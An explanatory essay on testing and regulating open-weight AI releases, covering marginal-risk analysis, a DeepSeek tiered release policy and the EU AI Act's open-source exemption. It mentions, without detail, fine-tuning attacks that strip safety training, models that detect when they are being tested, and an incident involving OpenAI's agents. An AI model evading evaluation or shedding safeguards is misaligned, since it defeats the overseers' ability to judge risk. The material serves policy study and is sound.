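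Testing whether a model's safeguards resist tampering is hard to do well. Besides fine-tuning the model, an attacker can delete parts of the network, merge it with another model, compress it to lower numerical precision or alter its internal signals as it runs. Casper and colleagues found that research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, and that safeguards that withstand one attack often fail against another. Even a single fine-tuning attack has many settings, and nobody yet knows which combinations are worth testing. A developer cannot test every attack, so its report should at least state which attacks the testers used and how much effort they put in.

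The number of training steps a safeguard survives, a common measure in this research, can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Testers also have to decide whose misuse they are simulating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that developers often leave this unstated or describe the attacker inconsistently. It proposes a profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. Testers would fix the profile before they start, much as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could dismiss a worrying result by claiming afterwards that no realistic attacker would have had so much help.

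The six attributes also separate things that Tse and colleagues' four types combine. A ransomware gang may have excellent programmers and plenty of money but no biologist, while a disgruntled biologist may lack both money and programmers. A model could help both, but with different parts of the work. For an open-weight release, the developer needs several attacker profiles because it cannot choose who downloads the model. The most powerful attacker is not always the most important one to test, since a government laboratory could extract a great deal from a model but hardly need it.

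Worst-case tests require access to the weights, so an outside assessor with only an API cannot carry them out in full. The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team considers full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, though it describes its ratings as best guesses. Tse and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal states as well as its weights. Developers of closed models can object that such access exposes their most valuable property, but this objection is weak for a company that plans to release the same weights to everyone a few weeks later, provided the assessor can keep them secure until then. The audit has to come before publication, because a flaw found afterwards is already in every copy.

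The Institute's other top priority is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which a developer has to plan long before release. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the model's training compute, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science or engineering than on general tendencies such as toxicity, and it was ineffective in one attempt on gpt-oss. A developer that filters its data still needs to test the resulting model.

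Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the "safety gap" before training begins. This gap is the difference in dangerous capability between the intact model and a version without safeguards. They cite evidence that it grows as models get larger, which makes the choice of model size partly a decision about safety. A developer that intends to publish the weights should consider the version without safeguards when choosing the model's size.

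A model needs new tests when its release channel changes, because results for a hosted service may reflect filters that downloaders will not receive. Tse and colleagues also want developers to periodically review several past releases together, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looked acceptable by itself.

Finally, the developer has to state how uncertain its risk estimate is. Safety training is the main protection that remains in a downloaded model, and the methods for judging how long it will last can overstate its durability. Some frontier models can also detect when they are being tested. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues say that estimates of residual risk should carry wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API, and that this should affect how developers use the estimates. Tse and colleagues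 do not specify how. A developer could reasonably give a range and publish the weights only if the upper end, and not just its best guess, is within the acceptable threshold.

### Model size, the cost of testing and rival suppliers

The largest models are expensive to run and retrain, which keeps most people from misusing them directly. Critics of strict tests can point to this cost, and it is a good reason to worry less about amateurs for now. But one capable group can do the retraining for everyone else, and some attacks may need no retraining. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

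The cost of testing is a more serious difficulty, especially for a university group or a small company. The best reply comes from European law, which requires regulators to act proportionately. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to model testing. A proportionate test must be suitable, meaning that it provides real information about the risk, and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would be equally informative. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

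Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model could help someone find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, including the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing is only weak evidence that a model would succeed there. BountyBench resembles the work of human security experts more closely but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the result, or some other sign, suggested a higher risk.

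Under this approach, most small developers would need to run only the cheap test. Mougan and colleagues would also judge the burden relative to a provider's size and capacity, and consider how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". Tse and colleagues likewise ask for only light measures when a model is well below the frontier.

A simple screening test can clear a model only if a model that fails it now will probably keep failing, but someone who downloads the weights may be able to train the model until it passes. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's abilities significantly above those advertised. The screening test for a downloadable model should therefore include at least a modest attempt at further training. This takes more work than running a list of questions, but far less than a full worst-case study. Mougan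 and colleagues also count open availability as an early sign of risk that could justify a more demanding test. They admit that there is no established method for weighing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes, so small developers cannot yet know in advance how much testing will be enough.

Strict tests could also drive users to less careful suppliers. *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarizes this argument with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". A business that needs to run a model on its own machines will not wait for a cautious developer if another offers a similar model now. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* says that US companies keep even their less advanced models closed while China apparently shares its best. Petropoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety testing,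 and that within weeks after gpt-oss came out, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Careful testing is rare enough to make this a real concern. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices for open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none. A single strict developer in such a market may achieve little more than a delay. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

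This is a good argument against letting each company decide how strict to be, but a common standard would largely answer it. The kind of security review in China that Cheung and Wang describe would cover several of the most likely alternative suppliers. The United States is further from a common standard. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary scheme reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Anthropic wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says it does not advocate a ban on open weights. It sells access to closed models, so rules that slow its open competitors would also benefit its business.

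The objection that caution keeps tools from defenders also applies to downloadable weights. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who considers this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The balance between attack and defense probably differs by field. Anthropic expects defense to be especially slow in biology, where a capable model might quickly help somebody weaponize a virus but the response could take years. A threshold that is sensible for hacking could therefore be far too lenient for pathogens.

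A harder objection to stricter tests accepts nearly all the claims about misuse made in their favor. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates, with great uncertainty, that open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It still judges the benefits to be larger, because open models reduce bigger risks later on, especially the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They tell developers to weigh benefits against risks, but their zones sort models by risk alone, and a worst-case test cannot measure a danger that release might prevent.

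## Judging a release by the risk it adds

A worst-case test measures what somebody could do with a model, but some of that may already be possible without it. If a chatbot gives clear instructions for picking a lock and dozens of websites do too, publishing the chatbot puts few extra homes at risk. Some researchers therefore want developers and governments to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the difference between the harm expected with the release and the harm expected without it. Thinking Machines Lab reasoned this way before it published its Inkling models.

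*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method from threat modelling in computer security and compares an open model with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Its 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open models, so some of them had a stake in the conclusion. Even so, the method does not always favor openness.

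### Six steps, applied to phishing

A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away a password or sending money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to one person. A developer that wants to publish a language model's weights could use Kapoor and colleagues' six steps to assess the risk of spear phishing. The numbers here are invented.

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Suppose a small criminal gang wants to send emails that mention each victim's employer and colleagues. A state agency would need a separate analysis, because it has other methods and far more staff.
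2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Criminals wrote such emails long before chatbots existed. Suppose this gang can write 100 a day by hand.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Email services and operating systems already filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. If the filters stop 95%, five of the gang's emails arrive each day.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. With the open model, the gang sends 10,000 emails a day and 500 arrive, which is 495 more than before. But a hosted chatbot might already let the gang send 8,000, even after the host bans some of its accounts, and 400 of those would arrive. Compared with the chatbot, publishing the weights adds only 100.
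5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. If email services improved their filters to stop 99%, only 100 of the 10,000 emails would arrive. Open models might help to build those filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This calculation assumes that the model's emails get past filters and deceive readers exactly as often as handwritten ones, which a real analyst would have to test.

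Published studies often lack the comparison in step 4. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. By their scoring, Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing left out existing defenses, evidence of marginal risk, and uncertainty. They concluded only that such studies could not show by themselves that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong. An incomplete study also cannot show that open models add no risk.

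Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because attackers had used automated tools for this for decades, defenders could use them too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned open image generator lets people without editing skills make them of a specific person, on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. People had already used open models to do this to real victims.

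The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, but in 2026 GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for Firefox in Epoch AI's test. Kapoor and colleagues stated that assumption openly, as step 6 requires, and expected the risk to change as models improved. A developer releasing a model today would have to repeat the analysis instead of citing theirs.

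They also acknowledge that the six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. The method cannot weigh added risk against added benefit, or count what people lose if a developer withholds a model. It also covers only threats somebody has already thought of.

### The NTIA report and US policy since

The US government applied this reasoning in a report on downloadable models, which an executive order from President Biden had required. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. "Dual-use" here refers to powerful models that could also serve dangerous purposes.

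In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while staying ready to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and concluded that the government should not restrict weights "at this time" but should collect evidence, evaluate it and respond to specific risks. It also recommended that the government keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

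NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. Without good evidence that open weights added much risk, the government would leave them alone. NTIA did not claim to have measured the marginal risk and found it small. Even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, it wrote, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. The weakness of waiting for evidence is that the best evidence of harm may come from a model that is already public, and the government can then restrict only later models.

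Federal policy has not shifted to restricting open-weight models since then. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such models. Some monitoring continues at NIST, which is also part of the Commerce Department and tests Chinese open-weight models after their release, as it did with GLM-5.2. But the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly still leave out open models, which NTIA advised the government to monitor.

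The United States also has less control over the choice than it did in 2024. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models highlights the limits of safeguards that developers control. If the United States restricted only its own developers' weights, the restriction would have little effect wherever people could download an equally capable Chinese model.

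### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek bases its release decisions on a comparison with existing models. Its 12-page policy summary, published on 3 December 2026, covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek assesses these risks separately for its hosted service and for public download.

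程 reports that, in each risk area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that release channel make the risk acceptable. 刘 distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that readily deceives them. The lack of such a tendency is less reassuring when the weights are published, because people who download them can train the model to behave differently. Before any public download, DeepSeek requires tests without server guardrails in all four risk areas.

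DeepSeek then compares the model with both the strongest open-weight models available at the time and leading models available only through controlled APIs. It compares them separately in each risk area and does not use overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre on average could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

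The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers in each area:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer it online and publish the weights after the standard assessment.
- L2: The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but remains below the frontier models. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to an unacceptable outcome, or red line. It must also reduce the risk, preferably by measures that still work after download, complete the tests without filters, consider a staged release, and obtain its ethics committee's approval.
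- L3: The model matches or exceeds the frontier models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line, and DeepSeek documents that margin internally.

Unlike the tiers, the red lines do not depend on what other developers have released. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the general framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek applies them using expert judgment, without fixed numerical limits. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with that release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability.

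The ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes a committee of at least seven people, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This should stop product managers from judging the safety of their own releases, but no committee member has to come from outside the company. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

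As 程 sets out, the model card and any technical report that DeepSeek publishes with a model must together cover at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider;
- its architecture, the types of data it handles, how much text it can process at once, and its number of parameters;
- its release channels and licence terms;
- its intended uses and known limits;
- the data used in pre-training and later training, and the treatment of personal information in those data;
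- a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including any external evaluation), the main conclusions, and the reasons for the release decision.

This is substantial disclosure, but DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. Someone deciding whether to trust an L3 release could therefore learn that a margin existed but not how wide it was or how DeepSeek had judged it. DeepSeek also counts licence and acceptable-use terms among its safeguards for open weights, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which places no limits on how people use them.

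### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek scores its new model from 0 to 100 in each risk area, with higher scores meaning greater dangerous capability. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading API-only model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 60 | 65 | L3 |
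| Loss of control | 30 | 30 | 52 | L2 |

In chemistry and biology, the new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it is in L1. In cyberattacks, it scores between that model and the API-only model, which puts it in L2. It is also in L2 for loss of control, where it equals the strongest open-weight model, because matching a reference counts as reaching it. In manipulation, it scores one point higher than the API-only model, which puts it in L3.

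Averaging the scores would have hidden this last result, because the new model averages about 50, barely above the open-weight reference at 48 and well below the API-only reference at 66.

DeepSeek could still approve the model for its hosted service, where it can filter requests and ban customers who run deception campaigns. Publishing the weights would require the committee's approval after red-line analyses for cyberattacks and loss of control, and the L3 result would block the release unless DeepSeek documented a safety margin for manipulation. The score of 66 cannot show whether that margin exists. The experts would have to judge how close the model, without filters, was to causing harm beyond the red line.

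Suppose DeepSeek retrains the model and its manipulation score falls to 63. The model is then in L2 and no longer needs a documented margin. A three-point difference could easily be a measurement error, so DeepSeek would be wise to treat a model this close to a boundary as if it were in the higher tier.

### Small increases and the rising baseline

Each release can raise the baseline for judging the next one. If DeepSeek published this invented model, the highest open-weight score for cyberattacks would rise from 55 to 62. Other developers might then publish models that scored 67, 72 and 77. Each of these would add only five points, but together with DeepSeek's model they would add 22, an increase that a reviewer might well have refused in a single release. The last model could also add the most risk, if it can complete the one step of an attack that earlier models could not.

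An L1 model cannot raise the highest score, because by definition it is weaker than a model people can already download. But it can still add risk if, for example, it is small and almost as good at hacking as a giant model, because far more people can run it. Comparing scores would not show this added risk.

The frontier reference also moves. A model that would be in L3 in January might be in L2 by June because a closed-weight developer has released a better one. The model would face a lighter requirement without having become any safer.

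A fixed limit is the best answer to this problem. If experts agreed that the red line for cyberattacks corresponded to a score of 75, the model that scored 77 would cross it, however little it added to its predecessor. DeepSeek's policy partly works this way. Any model that raises the highest open-weight score in a risk area is in L2 or L3, so DeepSeek must compare it with a red line before publishing the weights. But a red line that depends on expert judgment could drift too, since reviewers used to models that score 72 may find 77 less alarming.

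DeepSeek also addresses the problem by recording, for each harm it identifies, the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contributions. For the model that scored 77, the marginal contribution would be five points. The cumulative contribution would presumably be the 22 points added since the series began, although the published accounts do not include DeepSeek's method for calculating it.

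Recording the cumulative risk is better than looking only at the risk added by the latest release, but it does not limit the total. The accounts include no level of cumulative risk at which DeepSeek would stop publishing. A developer could make the record more useful by choosing a fixed starting date and publishing both the increase in risk since the last comparable release and the increase since the starting date. The developer would still struggle to count the risk its rivals add, but a public body could track that wider total as part of the monitoring that NTIA recommended.

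The risk from a single model can also grow after the comparison. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks. A new evaluation could then lead to warnings and better defenses, but not to a recall.

### The first developer and its followers

Under a purely marginal rule, the first developer to reach a dangerous level has to do the most testing and may have to delay its release. Once it has released its model, a competitor's slightly weaker model adds little further risk and passes easily. This gives every developer a reason to wait for another to release first. It also lets one careless release lower the requirements for everyone after it.

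Supporters of the marginal view can reply that the first release changes what attackers can do, while the fifth model of the same strength may change very little. Making all five developers prove the same point would waste money they could spend on defenses. If the first developer published its methods and results, the others could test their models more cheaply.

This reply justifies a lighter decision for followers but not skipping their tests, because without testing, nobody knows whether a follower's model is weaker in the areas that matter. DeepSeek handles this fairly well. It tests every model without filters before publishing the weights, even if the model turns out to be in L1, and it still puts a follower that equals the leader in L2. But the policy binds only DeepSeek, so a rival can take advantage of its releases without doing any of this testing.

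### Which models count as available

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as already available. In the worked example, the new model scores seven points higher for cyberattacks than the best open-weight model, but 16 points lower than the leading API-only model. A developer that wanted to publish could choose the API-only model as the baseline and report that the release added no risk.

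Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with a hosted model but warn against assuming that its safeguards work. That warning is fair, though safeguards that sometimes fail still stop some people, so the baseline should be what an attacker can actually obtain from the hosted model. If filters and bans reduced the hosted model's useful score for an attacker from 78 to 58, the new open-weight model would add four points.

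The baseline should also vary with the attacker. A model that a company keeps to itself gives outsiders nothing, and one that it shares with a few vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives criminals very little. A well-funded gang can use an open-weight model with trillions of parameters, but an amateur with a laptop hardly can. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the added risk minimal only when the model reproduces capabilities that are already both cheap and accessible.

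DeepSeek uses API-only models to decide when its strictest rule applies, but it rightly still requires a red-line analysis for a model that falls below them if that model equals or beats the best open-weight models.

A developer might also argue that a competitor will soon publish something similar, so its own release adds only a few months of risk. This is sometimes true, and the forecast belongs among the assumptions in step 6. But if five developers each expect one of the others to publish, all five can conclude that their own release adds almost no risk, and a dangerous model becomes public as a result. DeepSeek's open-weight reference set contains only models that people can already download, so DeepSeek can't use this argument when it assigns a tier.

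## Lighter duties for open models

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also test them. Some researchers, companies and nonprofits therefore think developers that publish their models' weights should face lighter duties, or at least no extra ones. They regard publication as a form of disclosure and worry that heavy requirements would leave AI in the hands of a few firms. The European Union has written part of this view into law.

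### The case for openness

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, would let governments restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure could reduce, and only if the evidence for that risk met a minimum level of confidence. He also points out that others besides developers can prevent harm. For example, banks can block criminals' payments, and companies that make DNA to order can control who gets it.

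Auditors, regulators and customers who have a model's weights can look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to put backdoors in the code it writes, before they rely on it. They can also run the model on their own machines, so they don't have to depend on a hosting company's privacy promises, which Brooks calls "parchment guarantees". A hospital, for example, can use the model without sending its information anywhere.

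Outsiders may find flaws that the developer missed, but they need access to the model to do so. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers of closed models offer special access to researchers who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety brought together researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. Its participants concluded that openness could improve safety by letting independent people examine models and build safeguards for their own communities. They also acknowledged gaps, including a shortage of multilingual safety tests.

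Many open developers are small, academic or publicly funded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code. Such groups rarely have a compliance department. Brooks adds that even a rich open developer is at a legal disadvantage, because a company that controls who uses its model can more easily comply with licensing or liability rules. He criticises several US states, including California and New York, for trying to make frontier developers liable for what other people do with their models.

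Brooks fears that these burdens would keep open models permanently behind the best closed ones. Businesses and public agencies would then have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies, an arrangement he calls "digital feudalism". Developers need a model's weights to make modified versions of it, and by August 2025 they had shared more than 160,000 such versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models.

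The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, applies the argument to cybersecurity. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions after closed models had refused to help. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia also has a commercial reason to hold this view, since every additional model can create demand for its chips.

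Brooks's demand for evidence is reasonable, but he also wrote in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits have since made that claim out of date for cyberattacks.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The provider is usually the developer that first makes the model available in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere or offers the model for free. The European Commission (2025), which enforces these duties, explained how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

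A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from three duties. It does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations. It does not have to prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

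The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission keeps these duties because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or copyright compliance.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. The description of use must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limits, and what is needed to integrate it. This information replaces some of the documentation that the exemption waives, but it need not include safety test results.

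The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A provider loses the exemption if it:

- limits the model to research or other non-commercial use;
- forbids people to redistribute it;
- requires another licence for particular commercial uses, or once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- gives academics free use but charges businesses;
- makes people buy support, training or maintenance to get access;
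- offers the model only on its own platform, where users must pay or see advertisements;
- collects personal data in exchange for access, except strictly for security.

A company that gives away a model can sell optional services, such as support, and still qualify for the lighter duties. A model released under Meta's Llama 2 licence would not qualify, because the licence sets special terms for very large companies.

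In other respects the European Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative. It does not require the training code, and it accepts proportionate licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It also lets providers verify users' identities for security reasons, so a gated download can qualify if the gate does not unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin.

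The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider then has all the ordinary duties, whatever the model's licence, and must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but not by arguing that safeguards make it safe enough. Disregarding safeguards is especially sensible for open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

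This exception follows from the reasons for the exemption. EU legislators wanted to encourage research and innovation, and they saw publishing weights and documentation as a form of transparency. Transparency can justify dropping some paperwork, but it does not reduce what an attacker can do with a very capable model.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this approach in place. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the publication of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, to 24 July. The law's main changes concern other parts of the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the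 Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the Act's fundamental approach as unchanged.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Fine-tuning a model does not normally make someone its provider. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

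If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. A modifier who crosses the threshold with an ordinary model becomes a new provider but has to document only its own changes and training data. One who crosses it with a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

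The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, the change that most worries safety researchers, falls below it because it uses far less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission could still decide that such a change had significantly increased the systemic risk, but a modifier who looked only at the computing threshold would have no reason to expect this.

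### Three invented releases

Suppose three developers based outside the EU each publish a language model in the EU. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text.

A university trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and publishes the model, data and code. A company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and its licence requires any business with more than 50 million monthly users to get separate permission. Another company trains a frontier model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

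| | Small, fully open | Mid-size, restrictive licence | Frontier, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
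| Systemic-risk duties | No | No | Yes |
| Compute above which a modifier normally becomes a provider (FLOP) | 5.6 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

The university already discloses more than the law requires, so it should need little effort to write the training summary. If it had trained the model on only 2 trillion tokens, the compute would have been about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is below the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose, so the university would probably have had none of these duties.

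The company with the mid-size model could avoid three duties by deleting one clause from its licence. The model would be just as dangerous, and it would not require a systemic-risk assessment under either licence. For models in this range, the exemption depends on how permissive the licence is, regardless of safety.

The MIT licence does not exempt the frontier developer from any of the rules. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks them up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to recall a model from the market, though this would not affect copies already downloaded.

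### The 2026 debate in the United States

Officials in Washington disagreed over whether to restrict open weights at all, mainly those of Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off US access to their models without a licence. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. These plans were stopped by officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived interest in them in July 2026.

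David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Critics like him fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from new rivals, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Technology companies then publicly backed a letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued that open weights would strengthen competition and reduce risk. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories by early August and quoted the letter's warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell mostly closed models.

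Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Anthropic agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but rejected the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

The administration backed down, at least for a time. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises *New York Times* reporting that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, they focused on making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the fight was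 mostly about money and market power. That seems fair, since both sides stood to gain commercially.

The White House finished its framework for voluntary reviews of closed models in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out reading it as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

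Congress has also considered promoting open models. A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, as the sponsor's office announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over accusations that they had copied American models. It describes a narrower response that includes bans on government procurement.

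The companies did not consider the matter settled. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Advocates of openness had prevented a ban, but the government had not decided whether open models should undergo safety reviews.

### Inspection, paperwork and safety tests

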